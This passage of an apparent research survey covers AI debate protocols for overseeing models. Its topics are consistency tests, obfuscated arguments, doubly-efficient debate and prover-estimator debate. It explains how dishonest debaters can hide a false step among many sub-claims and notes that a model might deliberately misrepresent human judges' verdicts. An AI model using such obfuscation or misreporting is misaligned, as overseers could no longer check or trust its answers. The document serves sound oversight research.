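A swap test can expose a contradiction even if nobody knows which verdict is right. Forecasters need tests like this because nobody knows the answers to their questions yet. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim and its negation a 60% chance each, and will pay 60 cents for a bet on either that returns $1. A trader can sell the forecaster both bets for $1.20, pay out $1 whatever happens and keep 20 cents. Paleka and colleagues use a refined version of this guaranteed profit to measure ten kinds of inconsistency. They set the limit for acceptable inconsistency at the profit from forecasts of 50% and 60% for a claim and its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded that limit on more than half of such pairs.

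Later models still give inconsistent probabilities to a claim and its negation. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it about events and their opposites in separate queries. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested, but it compared outcomes of the same event. A judge who sees one branch of a debate at a time is more like a forecaster answering separate queries.

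Making verdicts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. A forecaster who gives every claim a 50% chance never contradicts themselves about a claim and its negation. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote, but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong.

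Training a smaller model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise them together worked better, cutting the squared error for negations by 89% and the Brier penalty by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier penalty fell by only 2.7%. The equivalent in debate would be a judge who compares the reasons for two conflicting verdicts before changing either.

Using consistency itself as a reward would be risky. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular consistency tests, the forecasts became more consistent on those tests but not reliably more accurate. They suggest letting an adversary choose the tests, so that a model can't be tuned to pass just a few.

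The same kind of test works on debaters and on panels of judges. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), both debaters ended 61.7% of 240 debates more than 50% confident of winning, so at least one of them must have been overconfident each time. In Christiano's betting scheme, such debaters would keep accepting the judge's bets, so the judge would have to hear more cases than necessary.

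*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses disagreement between judges to prove that at least one falls short of a required accuracy. For instance, if two judges must each answer at least 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, they can make at most 20 mistakes between them, so if they disagree on 30 questions, at least one has fallen short. The method never raises a false alarm, but it can't detect mistakes that the judges share.

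### Consistent mistakes

A judge can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. For example, the earlier judge who trusted an out-of-date status page might give A3 a 10% chance and its negation 90% every time, regardless of which is asked first.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires two limits on systematic errors, since random errors should cancel out in training. The first limit is on how far human verdicts depart from the truth, and the second is on how far a model imitating the human judge departs from those verdicts. Trial debates in mathematics could test the human judges against known answers, but the results might not carry over to other subjects, and nobody has worked out how low the error must be. The model could also misrepresent the human judge's verdicts on purpose if it has aims of its own.

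Accurate verdicts on single questions would not be enough. The sketch warns that a debater may be able to defend a false claim with compelling deductions, for example by changing the meaning of a term such as "valid". Cross-examination guards against this, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which does not. Debate might also reject a true claim, as when a researcher knows from long experience that a plan will fail but can't break that knowledge down into steps.

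UK AISI's proposal to let the critic overrule a small fraction of the judge's answers deals with some systematic errors, but the critic would have to decide in advance which answers to overrule, and there are far too many questions to list. UK AISI suggests asking a saved copy of the critic about each question as it comes up, much as in cross-examination, and testing the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. The critic would still need to have thought through a great deal before the debate began.

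One reader of the proposal asked how to measure the judge's error rate when many of the questions have no known answer. One reply was to give some questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, and compare their answers with the judge's. Another was to raise the permitted fraction until the protocol stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. This would set the fraction by what is practical rather than by how often the judge is wrong.

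## What if an argument is known to be flawed but nobody can find the flaw?

A critic can be certain that a conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument for it is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls such an argument obfuscated, meaning that it contains an error that no participant can locate with the computation available. Debate then fails because the judge looks only at the step that the critic attacks, and the critic can only guess which step to attack.

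Suppose exactly one of the 64 leaves in the earlier tree is false, the critic picks a leaf at random, and the judge is wrong about any leaf 2% of the time. The critic picks the false leaf in one debate out of 64 on average, so the judge accepts the false claim 96.5% of the time. If all the leaves were true, the judge would accept the claim 98% of the time, so the verdict is almost no help in telling whether the tree contains a false leaf.

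### A number with a hidden factor

If a number *p* above 2 is prime, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. This calculation takes only about a dozen squarings and does not reveal the factors.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor below 90, so the debater claims that there is none in any of four intervals:

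| Sub-claim | Truth |
|---|---|
| No factor from 2 to 23 | True |
| No factor from 24 to 45 | True |
| No factor from 46 to 67 | True |
| No factor from 68 to 89 | False, because 83 × 97 = 8,051 |

The critic knows from the remainder that one sub-claim is false, but not which. If the critic challenges the third sub-claim, the debater splits its interval into smaller ones, none of which contains a factor. Eventually the judge tries a single number, such as 53, and finds that it doesn't divide 8,051, so the critic loses despite being right that the argument contains a false sub-claim.

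With a four-digit number, the critic could try all 88 candidates. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, has about 10³⁰⁸ candidates. The remainder test would take about 2,000 squarings, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors quickly. RSA encryption relies on this gap. The original proofs about debate did not run into the problem because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factors.

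The critic could instead defend the test by arguing that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is always right. But the dishonest debater can repeat the critic's own argument, that one of the two steps must be wrong and it is hard to tell which. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this reply to work. The proof of the test is short, so a judge can reason that the opponent would have found any error in it, whereas nobody would expect the critic to find a factor with hundreds of digits. They were more worried about subjects in which the judge can't compare how hard the errors would be to find.

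### Icebergs, trains and a ball on a string

The team ran into this problem in the human physics debates described earlier. By then they had added a rule that a debater must give up a small part of their score to choose which objection the debate pursues next. As Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can keep giving up points until the debate reaches it, then recover them by winning. A dishonest debater who attacks a correct argument keeps losing points and never finds a mistake. If the argument is obfuscated, an honest debater is just as likely to lose points without finding the mistake.

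Barnes and Christiano wrote out dishonest argument trees for questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, they could not tell which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than reading every node.

The honest arguments didn't look very different from the flawed ones. They were also long, and an error at any of many points could ruin them. One honest argument tree had about 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. At the leaves, the two sides' probabilities were at most about four percentage points apart, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

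An honest debater may need such a long argument because experts often know things for reasons they can't pass on to a layperson. A physicist may see that a problem becomes simple in terms of energy, and trust that approach because it has worked on many similar problems. A judge without that experience needs every step spelled out. The physicist's approach also shows that an opponent's argument about forces reaches the wrong conclusion, but it doesn't help find the mistake in that argument.

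### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano described a method for defending any answer, right or wrong. The debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, and repeats the process for both arguments. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has many substantial false claims to build on.

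In formal logic, a debater can use the recipe to hide a single error among any number of steps. Let *F* be the false claim and *A* any statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if *A* is true, the second assertion is false, and if *A* is false, the first is. A critic who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which assertion to attack.

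The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using two new statements, *B* and *C*. In the table, *X* stands for "if *A*, then *F*".

| Step | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If *B*, then *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true |
| If "if *B*, then *A*", then *A* | *A* and *B* are both false |
| If *C*, then *X* | *A* and *C* are both true |
| If "if *C*, then *X*", then *X* | *A* is true and *C* is false |

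Exactly one of the four steps is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, and still only one is false. A judge who checked ten of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but the judge can still break a question into a tree of sub-questions that the model can't answer. Barnes argued that such a tree leads to a wrong answer, and that nobody can always distinguish it from a tree that leads to a right answer without expanding the whole tree.

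For example, a judge who wants to know whether a large number is prime might ask copies of the model whether each interval contains a factor. "No" is correct for almost every interval, so a model that always outputs "no" will seem very accurate. The judge combines the answers and concludes that the number is prime, and training then makes the next model output that conclusion directly.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument has to be either small compared with the computation available or robust enough that only many errors together could overturn it. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

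One reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a similar idea into a protocol with a proof. Suppose a procedure for answering a question takes *T* steps, and a person could judge each one. As in the protocols described earlier, the proposer writes down the result of every step, and the critic names one as wrong. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement.

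An honest critic can always find an error in a false record by carrying out the same procedure and comparing results. At the first step where the two records differ, the proposer got a wrong result from correct earlier ones, so the critic can name that step. The proposer can't prevent this even with unlimited computing power. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the limits on both the honest debater's work and the judge's.

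The interval argument fails under these rules. If the agreed procedure is the remainder test, the record for RSA-2048 is long, but the critic can check all of it. A debater who wants to argue by trying every possible factor has to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions.

The proposer can supply the procedure instead of the developers. It can write a plan, justify it and then carry it out, and the critic can object to a step in the plan, the justification or the execution.

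### When people give different answers

The basic protocol assumes that human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which answers vary, as they would if a different person, chosen at random, answered each time:

1. At each step that needs a human judgement, the proposer states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Copies of the two debaters produce a random number together, as described earlier, and this decides whether the record says yes or no.
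3. The critic makes its own estimate of the probability and stops the debate if the proposer's figure is too far off.
4. If the critic stops the debate, many people answer the disputed question. The proposer wins if the share who say yes is close enough to the stated probability, and otherwise loses.
5. If the critic never stops the debate, the final result in the record stands.

One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The procedure excludes studies with clear flaws, and the proposer excludes one study after estimating that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study. The proposer wins if about three quarters of them see a clear flaw, so it has a reason to report disagreement accurately instead of pretending the answer is obvious.

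An honest proposer with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest proposer with a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority result of about 130 independent debates would raise the chance of a correct outcome to about 99%.

Stating probabilities creates a new way to cheat, because a proposer could misstate every probability by too little for the critic to notice. The proof therefore limits how much these small errors can add up by requiring the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that changing every probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final result by at most *K*ε.

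For example, suppose a procedure asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly. If the procedure reports the share of yes answers, these errors change the result by at most 0.1 percentage points on average, so *K* is 1. But if it reports whether the number of yes answers is odd, a single error reverses the result, and the result is wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that there is little point in asking fallible people a question this sensitive to errors.

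The rule "all must be true" is also sensitive. For the earlier tree with 64 leaves, *K* is about 64, although taking a majority vote on each leaf can reduce *K*.

The table shows roughly how the work grows. It leaves out constant factors.

| | Answers never vary | Answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each honest debater | *T* log *T* | *K*²*T* log *T* |
| Human judgements | At most one | *K*² |
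| Computing power allowed to a dishonest debater | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The number of human judgements doesn't depend on *T* directly, but the protocol saves human time only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

The constant factors are also very large. With *K* = 1, the protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof collects almost 20 million answers to the disputed question. They had a computer check a version of the proof with different constants, but the result is still better evidence about how the required work grows than about how much work a real debate would take.

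The protocol handles disagreement, but not mistakes that most people share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed both this kind of bias and obfuscated arguments as future work.

### The price of a complete argument

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by giving up debate's main attraction, that the debaters expand only the part of the argument they disagree about. For the code change, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice.

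*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why the full argument may be far too long. Human judgement is a computation, so in theory people could check a version of whatever the model did with only a polynomial increase in length, but that increase can still be enormous. For example, a model might answer a question quickly with a rule of thumb learned in training, while a justification people could check might be about as long as the entire training data.

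Barnes gave Filan a similar example. Suppose one debater has learned that thinking about energy usually makes physics problems easier, and the other says that thinking about forces works better. To settle this, they would have to go back through all the problems they learned from, which neither remembers in detail.

Barnes and Christiano were exploring a different approach for such knowledge, later called imitative generalisation. It searches for a written set of general lessons that people find plausible and that fits the training data, so that debaters can rely on the lessons without going through the data again. For instance, people would reject the lesson that any dog photographed in snow is a husky, even if it fitted every training picture. Barnes said nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work in practice.

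Another option is to bring back some of the branching. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10,000 steps of its own, and each takes 10,000 human-checkable steps to justify, so the complete argument has 100 million steps. If the proposer writes out its own steps and then expands only the one the critic disputes, the total is 20,000.

This also brings back obfuscated arguments. The proposer's own steps can now include answers that neither debater can check, such as "there is no factor in this interval". If one of 10,000 such answers is wrong, the critic may have to examine them all to find it.

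*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests testing whether the proposer can answer questions of this kind. The critic could choose two large primes, multiply them, and put similar questions about intervals for the product to a copy of the proposer that hasn't seen the debate. The critic knows the factors, so it can expose a false answer. If the copy says it doesn't know, that casts doubt on the proposer's confident answers about the original number.

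This works only if the critic can make up questions whose answers it knows and the proposer can't tell them from real ones. Some questions don't allow this. For example, nobody can work backwards from the output of a cryptographic hash function to an input that produces it. If the critic may choose the output, it can pick an input first and ask the proposer to find one that produces the same output. If the output is fixed in advance, the critic would have to find a matching input itself before it could ask a question whose answer it knows. One of the researchers acknowledged in the comments that they could not yet define when two questions are similar enough for failure on one to count as evidence about the other.

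### How serious is the problem?

Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can construct obfuscated arguments whenever they want. The team had written several and judged that a debater could become good at making them with practice. Barnes was still pessimistic and thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the problem is more than theoretical because obfuscation arose in the physics debates without anyone designing them to produce it. They suggest that debaters may tend towards it in some settings. Li and colleagues have since proved that, for arguments that depend heavily on every sub-claim, any protocol whose only access to human judgement is through questions requires a long search.

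A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more hopeful. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may often be hard, and perhaps people can recognise when it is. The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. For example, a debater asked for the best design can offer the best one found so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, the critic can win with somewhat more computing power. Factoring is unusual because a critic who doesn't find a factor gains nothing from the search.

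In 2025, researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, in which one debater gives probabilities for the other's sub-claims. Barnes praised the mathematics but commented that the work should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down, and that the protocol did not solve the original examples. A judge could always achieve soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but this would sacrifice completeness, because the judge would also reject honest arguments that are long and fragile.

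Barnes saw two kinds of hope, one of which is that the problem rarely comes up in practice. The method for building obfuscated arguments might not work for every claim, and honest debaters might usually be able to find a short, robust argument. In the physics debates, for example, the honest side might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But Barnes thought it was easy to find exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation.

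The other hope is a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. The two sides of the prime-number example differ in this respect. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly assess a proposed lemma, but they have no comparable way to identify which interval contains a factor.

A researcher at UK AISI agreed that the question needs more experiments, and thought those done since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who study each case in depth. Experiments should test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, because debate can beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin and still fail on arguments whose flaws nobody can find.

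## Can a debater be scored on the probabilities it gives to sub-claims?

In an obfuscated argument, nobody can find the flaw, so a critic who has to attack one sub-claim can only guess. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, replaces the critic with an estimator, which only has to assign a probability to each sub-claim. The proposer, here called the prover, must then identify a wrong estimate and whether it is too high or too low. A prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument can't do this reliably, so on average it gains nothing from an obfuscated argument.

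The main theorem of the 2025 paper contained an error. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version that changes the definition of stability and with it the size of the payoffs.

### What each round pays

The prover first answers a question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then begins with a claim and the probability *p* that the estimator has already given it.

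1. The prover says whether *p* is too low, about right or too high. This is *A*, which equals 1, 0 or −1.
2. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives the probability that the first sub-claim is true, then the probability of the second given the answer to the first, and so on.
4. The protocol uses these probabilities to draw a random true-or-false answer for every sub-claim, then applies the aggregation rule. The result, *M*, is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
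5. The prover receives the payoff below, and the estimator loses the same amount.
6. The prover picks one sub-claim for the next round. The estimator's overall probability for it becomes the new *p*.

The payoff is

*r*^*k* · *A* · (*M* − *p*)

where *k* is the number of the round and *r* is a number below 1. The rounds count down from *d*, the depth of the tree, to 0, so the stake *r*^*k* grows as the debate goes on.

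Suppose the estimator has given a probability of 80% to claim A, that the new function in the code change returns the right values. The prover argues that this is too high and breaks A into three sub-claims, all of which must be true for A to be true. The estimator now gives A1 a probability of 90%, A2 95% if A1 is true, and A3 70% if A1 and A2 are both true. Multiplying these gives A a probability of about 60%. The prover gains about 0.2 times the stake on average, because it correctly predicted that the estimator's new probabilities would imply a lower probability for A than the original 80%.

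An estimator whose successive probabilities agree loses nothing on average in these rounds, even if the probabilities are all wrong. They are checked against something outside the debate only in the last round, with *k* = 0, when the judge rules on the remaining sub-claim. In that round, *M* is the verdict and the stake is 1. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the ruling, so the prover can't adapt its evidence to the route the debate took. This is a limited form of cross-examination because it covers only the evidence at the leaves.

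The prover also has an initial reward. The protocol draws a random yes or no, using the estimator's probability of yes, and gives the prover *r*^(*d* + 1) if the draw matches the prover's answer. On average, the prover receives *r*^(*d* + 1) times the probability that the estimator gave to that answer. If both debaters are honest and the estimator knows the truth, the prover receives only this initial reward.

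### Ten sub-claims, one of them false

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a pull request that puts all its logic into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. Suppose a prover defends such a program with ten sub-claims that must all be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater has any idea which.

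The estimator gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says the estimate is too low, and the judge decides whether the sub-claim is true. The prover gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that it is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, so its average gain is zero. If the prover says the estimate is too high, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. In ordinary debate, the critic would attack the wrong sub-claim nine times in ten, and the prover would win each of those debates.

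The estimator has to get the 90% right. If it gave each sub-claim 98%, the prover could say "too high" every time and gain 0.08 on average.

The ten estimates also have to be consistent with the probability the estimator gives the whole claim. Suppose the claim is false and the estimator gives it 0%. If it gave each sub-claim 90% and treated them as independent, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and a prover that had called 0% too low would be rewarded for the difference. The estimator avoids this by making each probability depend on the earlier answers: 90% for the first sub-claim, 89% for the second if the first is true, and so on down to 0% for the tenth if the first nine are true. Exactly one sub-claim is then false, and each still has a 90% chance of being true overall.

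What the prover can earn from these estimates depends on what it knows:

| Sub-claims | Prover's best bet in the last round | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One is false, and the prover doesn't know which | Any | 0 |
| All ten are true, and the prover knows it | "Too low" on any of them | 0.1 |
| One is false, and the prover knows which | "Too high" on the false one | 0.9 |

A single debate can't distinguish the first two cases, because the dishonest prover also gains 0.1 nine times in ten. The difference appears only in the average over many debates.

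In the third case, the prover knows more than the estimator. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked about this, and Irving replied that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. He suggested that developers might arrange this by using similar models for both and letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts or context. The protection fails if the prover is a much stronger model.

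### Stability and the growing stakes

In the table's second row, an estimator that errs by only 0.1 on each sub-claim can give a true claim a probability of 0%. Ten small errors add up to a complete one. Stability measures how far this can go. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whatever probabilities the estimator gives,

|*P* − *t*| ≤ ρ · *e*

Here *P* is the claim's probability, calculated from the estimator's answers about the sub-claims, and *t* is the correct answer, 1 or 0. *e* is the largest error in the overall probability of any one sub-claim. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If all *n* sub-claims must be true for the claim to hold, ρ is *n*, as Li and colleagues point out, so the ten sub-claims have a ρ of 10.

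The protocol sets *r* = 1/ρ, so the stakes grow exactly as fast as the estimator can shrink its errors. Take the earlier tree with 64 leaves, which has a ρ of 4 and a depth of 3, and in which every claim rests on four sub-claims that must all be true. Suppose the top claim is true, but the estimator gives it only 60%, an error of 0.4. In every round, the prover says "too low" and follows the sub-claim with the worst estimate.

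The estimator can stay consistent for a while by spreading its error evenly. It gives each of the four sub-claims a 90% probability of being true, which makes the probability that one of them is false 40%, and it spreads the error the same way at the next level. But the error can't shrink by more than a factor of four per round.

| Round | Stake | Smallest error the estimator can have left | Prover's gain if the estimator tells the truth now |
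|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/64 | 0.4 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.00625 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.025 | 0.00625 |
| 0 (the judge rules) | 1 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |

The estimator loses at least 0.00625 whenever it gives up the lie, and the judge forces it to do so in the last round. The lie saved it only 0.4/256, about 0.0016, on the initial reward, so it would have done better to give the true claim 100% from the start. The same calculation works for any ρ above 1 and any depth.

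### What was wrong in 2025

The 2025 definition of stability also limited how much small errors could change the conclusion, but it applied only to estimators whose probability for each sub-claim was nearly right given any answers to the earlier ones. The corrected definition measures errors in each sub-claim's overall probability, which can be nearly right even if the estimator is badly wrong about how the sub-claims are connected.

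Suppose a claim holds if at least two of its three sub-claims are true, and all three are in fact true. An estimator that gives each sub-claim an independent 90% chance makes the claim 97.2% likely. A second estimator gives each pair of sub-claims a 5% chance of being false together, and rules out any other failure. It also gives each sub-claim a 90% chance, but makes the claim only 85% likely. The 2025 definition covered only the first estimator, so the argument looked very stable, since errors of 0.1 in the sub-claims became an error of 0.028 in the conclusion. The new definition also covers the second estimator and gives the argument a ρ of 1.5.

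Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and became authors of the revised paper. Their correction also changed which arguments the theorem covers. The 2025 theorem required errors to shrink as they moved up the tree. Barnes pointed out in a comment at the time that this excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that depends on every step. The revised theorem admits these arguments, but a large ρ makes the prover's guaranteed payoff very small.

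### The two halves of the theorem

The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions whose right answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people could check given enough time.

Completeness requires two things of the prover's argument. The prover must be able to answer every sub-claim in the tree correctly, and every decomposition must be ρ-stable. If each condition holds on all but a share γ of questions, then on all but 2γ of them an honest prover earns, on average over the random draws, at least

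1/ρ^(*d* + 1)

against any estimator, however much computing power it has.

Soundness says that for every strategy of the prover, there is an estimator with limited computing power that keeps the prover's average payoff over all questions below

*s*/ρ^(*d* + 1) + η

where *s* is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. The margin η can be as small as the developers like, if they give the estimator enough computing power.

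Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by using unstable arguments full of sub-claims that nobody can answer. However, an honest prover may lose with a correct argument if it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The prover needs only one stable argument per question, though, and training should teach it to choose that one.

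Together, the two halves limit how often the prover can be wrong if training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy, the other player responds as well as it can, and the prover can't do better by committing to a different strategy. Suppose the conditions for completeness each hold on all but a share ε of questions, and neither player could gain more than ε/ρ^(*d* + 1) by changing its strategy. The prover then answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, which is over 95% if ε is 1%.

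The prover has to move first because the proof constructs the estimator for a particular prover. Li and colleagues see this as a weakness, since the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in complicated ways. They argue that training is much more manageable when each player has an honest strategy that works against any opponent. They also note that the soundness guarantee holds only on average across questions, so the prover could still gain by lying on particular ones.

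### Probabilities that pass every test

The difficult part of the proof is showing that an estimator can avoid losses on sub-claims whose answers it can't work out. It needs only probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average, like the 90% for each of the ten sub-claims.

The proof constructs these probabilities through repeated correction. The estimator starts by treating every combination of answers to the sub-claims as equally likely. The next step is to find a test, meaning a calculation that uses the prover's abilities and gives a different average result for the true answers than for answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities. For example, if sub-claims about error handling were false more often than the estimates imply, a prover that recognised such sub-claims could keep betting "too high" on them. Adjusting the probabilities reduces the difference,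 and the process then repeats with a search for another test.

Each correction is a step of gradient descent, and known results about gradient descent limit how many corrections are needed before no test finds a difference larger than some small number δ. The prover's payoff in a round is itself one of these tests, so after those corrections the prover can gain less than 2δ per round on average. By lying, the prover can get at most these small gains plus the initial reward, which depends on how often its answers agree with the estimator.

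Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a list of corrections exists and is short enough for an estimator to apply by consulting the prover's strategy. Finding a good estimator is left to training, in which the estimator learns from its losses.

The list is short compared with the work of solving every sub-claim, but it can still be very long. If each claim has *q* sub-claims and the question has length *n*, the size of the estimator grows as

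*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*² / η²

The factor 2^(3*q*) arises because the estimator keeps a probability for every combination of answers, and *q* sub-claims have 2^*q* combinations. Each further sub-claim multiplies the factor by eight, so it is 4,096 with four sub-claims per claim and over a billion with ten. The protocol is therefore practical only if each claim has only a few sub-claims, which makes the tree deeper.

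### A guaranteed payoff of 1/256

Depth has a price too, because the guaranteed payoff shrinks by a factor of ρ with every level:

| ρ | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/128 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 1/16,384 |
| 10 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000,000 |

For the 64-leaf tree, honesty guarantees the prover 1/256, or about 0.004, in a game whose last round has a stake of 1. The equilibrium result ensures that over 95% of answers are right only if neither player can gain more than 0.00004 by changing its strategy. The estimator's η must be equally small, and because the estimator's size grows with 1/η², this alone contributes a factor of about 650 million to its size.

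On this tree, the protocol does no better than ordinary debate with a critic who picks leaves at random, since that critic would find a single false leaf in one debate out of 64. The protocol has an advantage only if a claim has many sub-claims but a much smaller ρ, so that no small group of sub-claims decides the outcome. Long proofs in which every step matters don't have this property, and neither does the earlier argument that a number is prime because no interval contains a factor.

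Even though the payoff is small, developers can use it to judge whether training has worked without knowing any of the right answers. Honest play earns at least 1/256 on questions that meet the conditions. By soundness, a prover that is right on a share *s* of questions averages less than *s*/256 + η against a good estimator. If η is 1% of 1/256 and the prover's average payoff is 95% of 1/256, more than 94% of its answers must be right.

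A low average doesn't show which condition failed. The prover may be lying, or it may be honest but unable to find stable arguments. A high average is informative only if the estimator is close to the best possible response to this prover, since any prover can profit from a poor one. Measuring the average would also take many debates. In the ten-sub-claim example, the bets typically vary by about 0.3 around their average, so it would take about 24,000 debates to reduce the standard error to half of 1/256.

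### Where stable arguments might come from

Stability is plausible when a claim has much independent support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover defending a code change could supply enough tests that a doubt about any one of them would hardly matter. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a stable version of an argument is possible if every judgement at the leaves has enough independent evidence. The proof adapts John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts by taking majority votes over several copies of each part. It used the old definition of stability.

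It is hard to know whether the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* describes pieces of evidence that all rely on the same assumption. If the assumption is false, they all fail together, yet each piece fails exactly as often as it would if they were independent, so spot-checking single pieces can't reveal the problem. For example, ten tests that the same model wrote from the same misreading of the documentation might all pass on a broken program. The corrected definition of stability allows for estimators that expect sub-claims to fail together, but it doesn't remove this difficulty, because the aggregation rule still has to give the right answer about the claim.

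A judge with consistent biases causes a different problem, which Charlie Steiner raised in a comment on the same post. Suppose the judge would accept every leaf of one argument that the code is correct, and every leaf of another argument that it isn't. The estimator gives a 50% probability that the code is correct. The prover can say "too low" and present the first argument, or say "too high" and present the second. If the estimator predicts the judge's verdicts on the leaves, it contradicts its own 50% and loses half the stake for that round. If it sticks to 50%, it loses later, when the judge rules. The estimator can't avoid this by being honest, because no single probability is consistent with both arguments.

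### Training language models on the game

Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of this game in *When Debate Fails*. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. In each debate, the top claim was that a particular answer was correct. The prover broke this claim into sub-claims and chose one after seeing the estimator's probabilities, then repeated the process until the chosen sub-claim counted as simple. Stronger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge. They checked the last sub-claim several times, and the majority decided.

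Both debaters began as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, which is tiny by current standards, and trained for up to 100 steps. The estimator learned at every step and the prover only at every fifth, in line with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to give the estimator time to respond to each change in the prover.

The scoring differed from the theory, in which the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The estimator instead learned to reduce its Brier penalty on sub-claims that the judging models had labelled. Both rules reward true probabilities, but the Brier rule treats every sub-claim alike, while the theory's payoff punishes the errors that the prover can find. The prover's reward encouraged it to expose bad estimates and to produce decompositions that led to correct final answers.

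Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its Brier penalty varied widely from step to step. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's, so Guan and Hou think that an untrained prover would have done about as well. With models of three and eight billion parameters, the Brier penalty still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model needed 200 gigabytes of memory and four days for 120 steps.

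A transcript from the three-billion-parameter model shows one likely reason. The first sub-claim didn't properly represent the claim above it, and the next wasn't directly connected to the first. The estimator answered close to 50% at every level, even though it could see the passage. When sub-claims don't bear on the claim, their truth isn't evidence for or against the claim, so comparing the estimator's successive probabilities can't reward honesty.

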